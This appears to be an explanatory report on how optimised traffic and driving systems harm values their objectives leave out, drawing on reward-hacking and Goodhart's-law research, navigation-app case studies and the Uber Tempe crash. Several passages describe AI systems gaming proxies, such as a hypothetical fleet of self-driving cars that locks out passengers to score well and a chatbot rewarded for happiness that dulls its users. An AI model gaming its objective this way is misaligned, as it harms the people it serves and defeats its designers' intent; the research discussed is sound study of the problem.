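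The requirement of a very low floor often fails too. Street life cannot fall below zero, so losing it can lower utility only so far, and only the first theorem is a useful guide to what will happen. But the floor is lower for some values than for others. A city would be a worse place to live if neighbours stopped chatting on the pavement, but it would soon run out of food if nobody could travel. If a council has time to look for only a few omissions, it should start with the values whose complete loss would be worst.

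It is harder to judge whether returns diminish. In the two-road case, each thousand vehicles moved saves the same 9.75 QALYs. If each thousand also did the same damage to street life, a swap worth making once would be worth making six times, so the program could never take it too far. The theorem does not hold when rates are constant like this. Anyone who thinks street life can absorb a few cars but not a few thousand is assuming the diminishing returns that the theorem needs.

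Finally, the robot in the model pushes its proxy to the limit, whereas the city's system has only limited controls and the council can switch it off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar distinction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They observe that most known cases of *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. Their theorems concern fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, as a QALY total does. Under the theorems' conditions, a sufficiently capable system with such an objective causes a catastrophe, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes.

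A program that controls traffic lights is far less capable than the systems they have in mind, but each new power lets it sacrifice more of what its score leaves out. If someone lets it set departure times, for example, it gains the ability to cancel trips by delaying them indefinitely.

A milder result fits most of traffic better. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) shows that, under five assumptions, any optimised AI agent puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation misses. This holds even if those aspects cannot get worse without limit. The argument adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which someone does several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of them.

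### Two remedies and a missing case

The first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. On the two roads, this would protect street life and leave the traffic on the motorway. The city would give up 58.5 QALYs a year, even if the residents would have accepted some extra cars. The remedy also requires the robot to avoid affecting what the paper calls a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". The city's system does not measure street life, so it could not tell whether it was keeping street life constant.

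The second remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This can fail if the robot will wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, because it could do so before the first review. In that worst case, the best policy is to turn the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only when the proxy benefits. The designer includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time, lets the robot make a small change, and then chooses again. Each step always raises utility if the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews.

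Because harm to a street shows up late, the council would have to limit how much traffic the program could move between reviews, and wait long enough to learn the effects. At every review, it would also have to know what people currently care about most, including things the score omits. A council that knew this would have left less out of the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state, but their proof relies on the assumptions behind both.

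The model leaves out an important kind of proxy, one that responds to everything people care about but is still too simple. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also studies when maximising a proxy does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth found the model insightful but objected that it covers only proxies that omit attributes.

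Cross and colleagues prove a result for this case, assuming that the feasible states are bounded and that the agent values every attribute, though it may trade one for another at different rates from people. The frontier is the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some agent of this kind will take people's utility down to *η* or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state that people value at only *η*. Their example is a restaurant run by an agent that values the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on the exchange rate, it may serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to zero.

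Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such agents exist, and say nothing about how likely training is to produce one. The city still has a practical reason for caution. A full street and an empty street are both on the frontier. If the council adds street life to the score at 0.11 QALYs a year per resident, the program still sends every vehicle down the street, but at 0.12 it sends none.

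### Omission and three other mistakes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty objectives into three classes. In *misweighting*, the objective includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological error*, called a "wrong measure" in this report, the objective uses an unsuitable quantity for the right concern, such as average speed instead of journey time. In a *scope error*, the objective measures too few places or times. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

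Omission has no class of its own in this scheme. When Pan and colleagues tested a pandemic policy whose score ignored political cost, they listed the mistake as ontological. For someone writing an objective it is worth keeping separate, because the repair is different. Suppose that residents, if anyone asked them, would value their street life at 0.15 QALYs each a year. The street plan would then really cost 76.5 QALYs, and the motorway, at 60, would be the better choice. Each of these mistakes hides that:

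| Mistake | What the score counts | Apparent cost of the street plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Health near both roads, and street life at 0.15 per resident | 76.5 |
| Omission | Health near both roads | 1.5 |
| Misweighting | The same health effects, and street life at 0.05 per resident | 26.5 |
| Wrong measure | The same health effects, and street life judged by the number of people on the pavement, which bus passengers keep up | About 1.5 |
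| Scope error | Health and street life, but only near the motorway | 0 |

The program picks the street in all four faulty cases. The council can correct the weight with a better survey, the measure with a better instrument and the scope with more monitors. To correct an omission, someone first has to think of the value, and nothing in the system's data will show that it is missing.

Leaving a value out of the score is mathematically a misweighting, with the weight set to zero. If the weight is positive, however small, a large enough loss of that value will outweigh a small enough gain in the values the score includes, but at zero no loss is large enough to do so.

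A measure can do just as much damage by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to its goal, receives a large reward, *M*, for reaching the goal, and must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the agent just *M*/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there, because a steady *M*/20 adds up to more than an occasional *M* followed by a long wait. Free-flowing roads are a means of getting people to places. If a city rewards the program for free-flowing roads as an end in themselves, the program can collect the reward by keeping people off the roads.

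### Goodhart's law

Before adopting a proxy, a careful engineer will check that it rises and falls with what people care about. The council could compare a year of QALY estimates with surveys of residents and might find a strong correlation, but that correlation could weaken once the AI starts maximising the estimates. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this principle, now known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

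There are several ways for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use a list of four that Manheim and Garrabrant drew up. The traffic examples are invented:

- **Regressional.** The proxy contains some error, so choosing the highest score also selects errors in its favour. The street with the cleanest air reading is more likely than most to have a monitor that reads low.
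- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range of conditions and behaves differently outside it.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Streets with many bicycles may have healthy residents, yet delivering bicycles to a street need not make anyone healthier.
- **Adversarial.** People manipulate the proxy. If collision reports keep traffic away, residents may report collisions that never happened.

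The extremal kind matters most for the two-road case. In ordinary traffic, drivers avoid a narrow street because it is slow, so a year of data will contain hardly any days with hundreds of vehicles an hour on that street. On the days in the data, plans that expose fewer people to exhaust probably do please residents more. But the program searches for the plan with the least exposure, and that plan creates conditions that the data never covered.

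A proxy can be right about almost every outcome and still lead an optimiser to choose the worst one. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which the trains collide, at 0. An agent that gives the first three the same values but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so a single wrong value becomes much harder to find.

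The usefulness of a proxy's correlation with the true goal depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an error independent of it. If both terms follow a normal distribution, the correlation between *M* and *G* fades very slowly as selection narrows to the options with the highest *M*. By the paper's approximation, an overall correlation of 0.99 remains useful until the selection is down to roughly the highest-scoring option in 50 billion.

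With fat-tailed errors, where very large ones are not so rare, the proxy fails much sooner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a correlation *ρ*, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1).

A correlation of 0.9 is enough to safely pick about the top half of the options, and 0.99 is enough for the top 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent takes 0.99995, and a routing program that compares 1,000 plans and uses the best one would need 0.9999995.

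The city's errors probably resemble the second kind. Leaving out street life makes almost no difference to most plans but a very large difference to the few that fill a street with traffic. Those plans also score well because they fill the street, so the error depends on what the program is optimising for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the size of the errors depends on the goal, the damage from over-optimising can be unlimited in theory, though the loss of street life has a limit.

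*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) precisely defines exceptions to Goodhart's law. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, but the goal keeps rising. This happens when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum while the proxy rises. A council that sees the correlation weaken therefore can't tell from that alone whether its policy is doing harm, and has to ask the residents again. A high correlation doesn't rule out harm either, since Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in simulations where proxy and true reward were still strongly correlated.

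### The cars that lock their doors

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a company that sells self-driving cars which are safe but not yet expert, and lets them go on learning from experience on real roads. The reward is

*R* = *c*ₛ*R*ₛ + *c*ᵤ*R*ᵤ + *c*𝒸*R*𝒸,

with one term each for safety, usefulness and comfort, and coefficients that set their relative importance. An accident costs 1 point of safety. The usefulness term subtracts the average amount by which a car falls below the legal speed. The comfort term penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

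One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway at exactly the legal speed. They have no accidents, and their motion is almost perfectly smooth because no passengers interrupt it. The designers had left people's ability to use the service out of the reward. They had also used speed as a measure of a car's usefulness, although it is a poor one when nobody is inside.

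Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the story to separate two kinds of learner. A *strategic* learner changes the world while it optimises, as the cars do when they get rid of their passengers. An *agnostic* learner optimises without affecting the world, and any harm comes later, when people use the result. An example is a film service that learns its customers' tastes from records and then turns out to encourage binge viewing. They argue that only strategic learners pose a problem specific to AI. The harm from an agnostic learner may still be catastrophic, but it belongs with the side effects of other technologies, such as the effect of petrol engines on the climate. A definition of misalignment that covers every unforeseen consequence would class all technology as unsafe and wouldn't help anyone decide what to prohibit.

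That is a sensible aim for a definition, but it puts the line in the wrong place for a council setting an objective. The program in the two-road case need not learn anything. A clerk could compare 60 with 1.5 and send the traffic down the street, and the residents would lose just as much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which systems are at risk. They suggest that the strong form of Goodhart's law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the environment it operates in, even one without machine learning. They add that tests on a fixed set of data miss the danger because the data cannot respond to the algorithm.

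The proof that learning from data is non-strategic also depends heavily on its definitions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a verifier judge whether a sequence of events is acceptable, and the verifier sees the states of the world but not the program's actions. A program trained on fixed records cannot alter those records, so the verifier reaches the same verdict on every version of the program. This is correct for the records, but if 6,000 drivers follow the program's predictions, tomorrow's traffic will differ from the data.

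Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identify an extra danger in learning on the road. A program that experiments with live traffic can discover tricks that nobody listed, and people suffer the consequences while it searches. The researchers consider all such training unsafe. For a program that learns in a simulator, they suggest having a person watch randomly chosen runs. If the person watches enough runs and finds every one acceptable, the program is probably acceptable in nearly all runs. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 run in 100 is bad, the person has to watch about 300.

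The check assumes that people can recognise a bad run on sight, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they always can. They imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and gradually makes them less intelligent. Their simulator does not track intelligence. Anyone watching the fleet would notice cars without passengers, but someone watching Alder Street in a simulator that models only vehicles would see 600 of them pass every hour without a collision, and would have to remember unprompted that children used to play there.

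## What navigation services have left out

A council can look to the record of existing navigation apps for values its own system might miss. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane, 2021) cites estimates that up to 60 per cent of drivers use such an app every day. The apps usually minimise the driver's own travel time, so people outside the car affect the route only if they slow it down.

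### Short cuts through towns

In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. In October 2024, drivers who followed Google Maps around a motorway queue in the Italian mountains got stuck in the villages on the way. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues describe both episodes in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*. The apps minimised each driver's travel time and left out the residents' use of their own streets. These episodes show that such jams happen, but not how often, or how many of the cars would have come without the apps.

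Most of what is known about the responses also comes from the press. American newspapers reported that in January 2018 Leonia closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour, and that a judge struck down the closures later that year. In Los Angeles, residents of Baxter Street, one of the steepest in the city, complained to reporters in 2018 that apps were routing drivers onto their street who lost control on the hill. The city then made part of the street one-way. The apps had left out safety on a road that is much more dangerous for a stranger than for someone who drives it every day.

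When the council closes a street or makes it one-way, it in effect adds a constraint to a routing program it does not own. But it has to do this street by street, usually after the harm has started.

The Swiss canton of Uri has better records. The A2 motorway runs through a narrow valley there to the Gotthard road tunnel, which carried almost 7.1 million vehicles in 2024. When queues form, navigation systems send drivers onto the cantonal road, which passes through the villages. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) reports that the A2 has 21.7 per cent of Switzerland's motorway jam-hours but only 15.9 per cent of its motorway traffic. Those figures measure congestion, not the share of drivers whom apps divert. The complaint that diverted cars block buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles comes from the residents' own campaign, which gathered over 3,000 signatures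 for a petition in 2023.

The tunnel admits at most 1,000 vehicle units an hour in each direction, with a lorry counting as three. So if drivers leave the queue, pass through the villages and rejoin near the entrance, the tunnel still takes the same number each hour. They get through sooner only because others wait longer. An app records a saving for each driver it diverts, although the total wait for the tunnel is unchanged and the villages now have the traffic. An objective that added up everyone's time would give this detour no credit, even if it placed no value on the villages. (Drivers who cross by the Gotthard Pass instead do relieve the tunnel, but snow and ice keep the pass shut for about half the year.)

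The canton has since reduced speeds on the A2 and closed ramps at key motorway entrances, which makes it harder for drivers to rejoin ahead of the queue. Zeiter and colleagues object that such measures address the diversion but do not directly address the pollution that residents breathe.

### When most drivers follow an app

Cornacchia and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome as more drivers adopt the same navigation service. They generated realistic trips from the GPS records of private cars, and got routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who follow the service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and ran each step ten times, choosing the followers at random each time. The other drivers took a slightly lengthened version of the fastest route, to imitate human error.

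When few drivers follow a service, the number of road segments in use rises slightly, by about 1 per cent at most. Above a threshold of roughly 25 to 50 per cent adoption, it falls, because a service tends to give the same route to everyone making the same trip. The ranges in the table cover the different services at busy times:

| City | Fall in road segments used, at full adoption | Share of CO₂ on main roads, from no adoption to full adoption | Largest cut in CO₂ |
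|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 17.6% to 36.3% | About 27%, at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 9.9% to 26.4% | 19–22% at full adoption for Google and TomTom; about 12% at 60–70% for Mapbox and Bing |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 26.0% to 33.7% | 3.3% on average, at 20–70% adoption |

The main roads in the third column are highways and major arterial roads, which make up about 6 per cent of each city's network. In Rome, four of the services eventually led to more CO₂ emissions than if nobody had followed them, by up to 9.1 per cent for Bing. At quiet times, the services reduced emissions in most cases.

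Cornacchia and colleagues present Leonia as an extreme case of the same phenomenon, but their simulated drivers moved towards highways, while Leonia's trouble came from drivers leaving them. This may be because the researchers made each service use typical conditions for the time of day, not live ones, to keep the routes consistent with the simulated traffic. Without live data, the services could not respond to a queue by suddenly sending cars through a small town. The simulations are therefore good evidence that apps bunch traffic together, but they cannot confirm or rule out harm like Leonia's.

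They also count emissions by road and not by the number of people nearby. Bunching traffic on a main road is bad for health if the road has 20,000 neighbours, as in the two-road case, but may be good if it crosses empty land. Cornacchia and colleagues describe the fall in the number of roads used as an inefficient use of the network, which is fair as a description of congestion. But in Milan, TomTom's fastest routes took all simulated traffic off about 2,100 road segments, and anyone who lives on one of them might call that an improvement. A council that adopted "use more of the network" as an objective would reward the program for sending traffic down streets like Alder Street.

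Measurements of real traffic are scarcer. A 2021 study by Google Maps in Salt Lake City found that navigation cut travel time by 6.5 per cent and CO₂ by 1.7 per cent on average, but Cornacchia and colleagues warn that nobody outside the company can replicate the study.

### Why greener routes may not add up

Some apps offer a route that uses less fuel. The Italian simulations included TomTom's version, and its emissions followed much the same pattern as those of the other services. In an earlier version of the paper, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2024) conclude that whether routing is eco-friendly depends on how drivers behave collectively as well as on the individual route.

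The reason is the one behind Pigou's two roads. If *x* cars use a road and each burns *e*(*x*) litres, one more car adds about

*e*(*x*) + *x* · *e*′(*x*)

litres to the total. An app that compares routes for one driver counts only the first term and leaves out the extra fuel that the other cars burn.

This omission can make green routing increase total fuel use. In an invented example, 100 drivers use a motorway and burn 2 litres each. A shorter road through a town carries 20 local cars. Each car on it burns 1 + *n*/50 litres, where *n* is the number of cars there, so the local cars burn 1.4 litres each and the total for both roads is 228 litres. An app then offers each motorway driver whichever route burns less. Drivers keep switching until the town road has 50 cars and a trip on either road burns 2 litres. By then 30 drivers have switched and save nothing, the local cars burn 0.6 litres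 more each, and the total has risen to 240 litres. The total is lowest, at 227.5 litres, when only five drivers switch. Each further driver who switches adds more to other people's fuel use than they save on their own.

Whether real cities behave like this depends on how congested the shorter roads are. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier simulations with mixed results. In one, the network's fuel use fell in most cases, and fell further as more drivers used eco-routing. In another, emissions fell in some cities and rose in others. The paper's own model covers commuting in San Francisco, Dallas, Pittsburgh, Miami, Denver and Philadelphia. Drivers choose routes using a combined measure of time and carbon, and traffic settles into a user equilibrium on that measure. Total emissions were lower than when drivers considered only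 time, but the extra travel time already made green routing inefficient in some of the cities.

Shi and colleagues also find that as the population grows, drivers who care about carbon are likely to crowd onto the shortest routes. At average city speeds of 30 km/h or less, a 1 per cent change in speed alters the fuel used per kilometre by less than 1 per cent, so shortening a trip usually saves more fuel than speeding it up. In their model, widening the worst bottlenecks, which make up 0.46 per cent of road links, cut emissions by 3 per cent and travel time by 28 per cent. However, the model ties the number of trips to population, so it does not account for people driving more because the roads have improved. It also omits the effects on people who live beside the widened roads.

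A city that controlled the routes could avoid the adding-up problem by minimising total fuel. Kuncheria and colleagues simulated this for the San Francisco Bay Area, with about 19 million trips a day. They compared it with two other patterns: drivers who each minimise their own time, and the system optimum for time. These are the results for San Jose:

| Effect in San Jose | Each driver's own time | Total time | Total fuel |
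|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicle miles on residential streets | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Delay on residential streets, in vehicle-hours a day | 62 | 41 | 900 |
| Share of schools near busy roads | 9% | Slightly more | About twice as many |

The routing program saved fuel by moving cars from highways to local streets. In Oakland, where local roads had less room for the displaced traffic, delay on residential streets rose thirtyfold. The program left out quiet streets and children's health, which harmed residents and pupils. A school counts as near a busy road if a road within 250 metres carries more than 25,000 vehicles a day.

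Estimated highway accidents fell sharply at the same time, but the researchers had not yet modelled accidents on the city streets where the traffic had gone. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether accidents fell overall, and it would mislead a council that relied on it to check the fuel objective's effect on safety.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The simulation calculates fuel use from the average speed on each stretch of road and leaves out the stopping and starting that uses so much fuel on local streets, so it probably underestimates fuel use there. Kuncheria and colleagues acknowledge that the fuel results are very sensitive to this part of the model. There is also a case for moving the traffic. San Jose's disadvantaged districts have 32 per cent of the population but 55 per cent of the delay when drivers choose their own routes, because many of these districts are near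 highways. Vehicle miles driven in these districts fell under both alternatives.

### Whose air a healthy route protects

An objective based on health can also leave people out. In *Modeling the Travel Time—Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice*, Avci, Bao and colleagues (2026) designed a router for New York that reduces the fine particles drivers breathe on the road. They estimated the concentration of traffic particles on every street with a model of how exhaust spreads through the air. A driver's exposure on a street is that concentration, *q*, multiplied by the time spent there, *t*. The router then minimises the sum over the whole trip of

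*t* · (1 − *α* + *α* · *q*).

If *α* is 0, this gives the fastest route, and if *α* is 1, the route with the least exposure. Values in between give a compromise between speed and exposure.

The researchers applied it to 790,000 pairs of origins and destinations, which account for 1.48 million daily commuters. Compared with the fastest route, the healthiest one cut exposure by a median of 42 per cent and took a median of 28 per cent longer. That adds roughly three minutes to the median fastest trip, which takes ten and a half. Reductions in exposure this large are possible because parallel streets in Manhattan can differ in traffic pollution by a factor of two or more.

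These percentages apply only to particles from traffic, and only to the people in the cars. Avci and colleagues accept that the health benefit may be small in absolute terms, because New York's air is fairly clean by world standards and commuting takes up a small part of the day. They therefore report exposure and do not estimate illness or deaths.

The objective leaves out residents' exposure, although the healthier routes use more local streets and fewer highways. Those streets are clean partly because few people drive on them. The model holds traffic and pollution fixed, so it can recommend the same clean street to any number of drivers without accounting for the pollution they would add. Avci and colleagues note that widespread use would change both traffic and pollution. A driver might spend two minutes on such a street, while the people who live there breathe its air for much of the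 day. A city with a QALY objective would have to count both groups, and it could easily find that the healthier route for drivers was worse for health overall.

Zeiter and colleagues estimate the effect of traffic on residents instead. Their model simulates each vehicle's route through six villages in the Gotthard valley, estimates its exhaust second by second, and calculates the resulting concentration of pollution at people's homes. In Schattdorf, the largest village, nitrogen dioxide at the homes fell when some drivers changed route to avoid congestion. Most of the improvement came when 5 per cent of vehicles could switch every six minutes, and higher shares added little.

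That result seems to favour rerouting, but it comes from a single run for one village at eight o'clock on a July evening. The cars could choose only between streets inside the village, so the run shows that spreading out traffic that has already arrived may help residents. It did not test whether to send the traffic there. A village with a single main road would gain little even from spreading traffic out.

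The comparison between villages is more relevant to Leonia and Alder Street. On a busy Saturday in July, the average burden of traffic pollution per resident was highest in Wassen, because the motorway exit leads straight into the village. It was much lower there on a quiet Wednesday in November. In Schattdorf the burden was about the same on both days, since residents' own weekday trips replaced the detour traffic. Schattdorf still had the largest total burden because it has the most people. A program that minimised the total would therefore tend to protect Schattdorf first, while one that protected the worst-off residents would start with Wassen.

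These concentrations are all model estimates. The main model leaves out wind, although the villages lie in a mountain valley, and Zeiter and colleagues have not checked its output against independent readings. It also treats all nitrogen oxides as nitrogen dioxide, which may overstate roadside nitrogen dioxide by a factor of three or four. When Zeiter and colleagues corrected for this, the villages stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the estimated levels.

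### How to list the omitted values

Kuncheria and colleagues began with more than 100 indicators from transport research and city policies, and kept 23 that they judged important and measurable. Six of these concern neighbourhoods, four safety, six mobility, four equity and three the environment. Each applies to individuals, communities or the whole city, and to the rush hour or the whole day. In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) starts with six kinds of effects that a fleet of self-driving vehicles has on the systems around it: physical and economic mobility, the environment, local community needs, infrastructure, commerce and traffic laws. For each, he proposes one measure that treats those systems as fixed and another that allows them to adapt.

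A council could combine the two approaches in the following procedure, before it lets a program optimise anything:

1. List the groups a route affects, starting with those who are not in a vehicle. On Alder Street these include residents, children, pedestrians, cyclists and the fire crew. For each group, write down what it uses the street for and whether the score would change if that use stopped.
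2. Mark the places where the same traffic does more harm, such as schools, steep hills, busy crossings and the exits of fire stations. Record who lives or studies there too. In San Francisco, schools where at least three quarters of pupils belong to ethnic minorities are 24 per cent of all schools but 47 per cent of those near busy roads.
3. Repeat the exercise for different times. A street that can take extra cars at noon may be full of children at eight in the morning. Then consider the next ten years, because people move house, shops close and parents change how their children get to school.
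4. Collect the laws that apply on each street, including turn bans, weight limits and access restrictions, and make them constraints. If the council wants new restrictions, it should check that it has the power to impose them, since Leonia's failed in court.
5. Compare the planned traffic with the street's existing class. Many classifications consider only how a road serves vehicles, so Kuncheria and colleagues combined that with the use of the land beside it, which let them separate residential streets from commercial and industrial ones.
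6. Simulate several objectives and compare every indicator, especially those that no objective contains. Look for any that get much worse, and check that an apparent improvement covers the places where the traffic went.

Comparing planned traffic with road classes can reveal a problem nobody has named, because a street's class reflects an earlier judgement about what the street is for. If a plan gives a residential street the traffic of a main road, the council has a reason to investigate, even if its list omits what the residents would lose. The comparison can also give false warnings, because old classifications also protect streets whose residents had the most influence when the city drew up the classes.

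The list should not go straight into the objective. Gilbert suggests measuring access to healthy food by counting the homes where getting to a good food shop takes little longer than getting to the nearest poor one. He points out that a routing system could raise this number by making the poor shops harder to reach, but he still thinks a crude measure is better than ignoring the effect. That is persuasive if people use the measure to notice harm, but less so if a program tries to maximise the measure. The council can start by only monitoring a new indicator, and decide later whether it belongs in the score or in a constraint.

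Published indicators also have gaps. None of the 23 in the Bay Area framework measures noise, which did more damage than air pollution in the Warsaw estimates, and none measures children's play or conversations between neighbours. To find out about play and conversation on Alder Street, someone from the council has to spend time there and ask people how they use the street. This has to happen before the diversion changes how they use it.

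## What self-driving vehicles have left out

A navigation app only picks the streets. The driver still decides how fast to approach a crossing and how much room to leave a cyclist. In a self-driving vehicle, software makes those decisions too, so its designers have more values to account for.

### Rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning. The sample included every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from specialist ones. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and devised eight checks for a reward function:

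| Fault to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of the 9 they could calculate |
| Tolerates more risk than people do | All 9 |
| Has a loophole that the program learns to exploit | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Leaves out an outcome | No count |
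| Counts an outcome twice | No count |
| Comes from trial and error | All 8 whose designers described their method |
| Lacks a full published description | 9 of 10 |

The first fault is treating a means as an end. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. One of the papers they studied introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, in 2017. Its reward at each step was

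Δ*d* + 0.05Δ*v* − 0.00002Δ*c* − 2Δ*s* − 2Δ*o*,

where *d* is progress in metres, *v* is speed in km/h, *c* is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* and *o* are the shares of the car on the pavement and in the opposite lane. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores about 500 and a parked car scores 0. The crash ends the trip, so the car loses the points for the second half, but the damage itself costs no more than 0.02 millimetres of progress.

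The third check finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If *p* is the probability of arriving safely, this happens when

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(arrival) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash),

where *G* is the total reward for a trip. One of the two reward functions that passed the second check was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Suppose that crossing takes four seconds. A safe crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. Driving has the better expected score unless more than about one crossing in six ends in a crash.

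At junctions where something blocked the car's view, the limit was 60 seconds. Waiting then scores −3, which raises the tolerable risk to about one crash in three crossings, even though these are the junctions where a car has most reason to wait. With the 20-second limit, the designers would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 points to about 180,000 to reduce the tolerable risk to one crash in 100,000 crossings.

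Knox and colleagues compared the nine results with the crash rates of American drivers. None of the reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

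Low crash penalties can be justified on practical grounds, because a program that is still learning to drive crashes often, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All of this work comes from research projects, so it doesn't show how often any commercial car crashes.

Some of the faults are harder to correct than a wrong weight. If a reward leaves out passengers' comfort, nothing in it discourages sudden acceleration. This is a milder form of the mistake that sent the imaginary fleet off without its passengers. Progress is also hard to measure. If every metre counts equally, a service that always drops people halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

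Later work has organised the field more than changed it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts reward terms into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, but criticises how researchers combine them and says they neglect driving context. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the typical reward is still a weighted sum. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes a better safety term, based partly on formal rules for keeping a safe distance, because simpler terms miss much of the complexity of real driving. A better term helps only if its weight is large enough, which Knox's third check can test.

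### A pedestrian away from a crossing

Official investigations of real cars describe what the engineers designed the software to do, so they can help distinguish a missing value or rule from a failure of perception or planning.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

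- **5.6 seconds before impact.** The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds.** The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each change the software discarded the record of her movements, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds.** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, so the software began a one-second pause during which it suppressed braking.
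- **0.2 seconds.** It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car was still travelling at about 39 mph just before it hit her.

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. The engineers had made this perception failure likely, because their design, according to the NTSB, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This could happen even if everyone at Uber valued such people's lives, because the value of a pedestrian's life could not affect the car's plan when the software did not recognise a pedestrian.

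The pause had a reasonable purpose, which was to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the software gave her no warning when the pause began, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

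The software also left out the value of making an unavoidable collision less severe. Once it calculated that it could not avoid a collision, it had no instruction to brake as hard as possible. Braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² for 1.2 seconds would take about 19 mph off a car's speed, but the design also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which would cut the reduction to about 8 mph. Uber later changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements and to use its maximum braking even when a crash was unavoidable.

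### Pulling over after a collision

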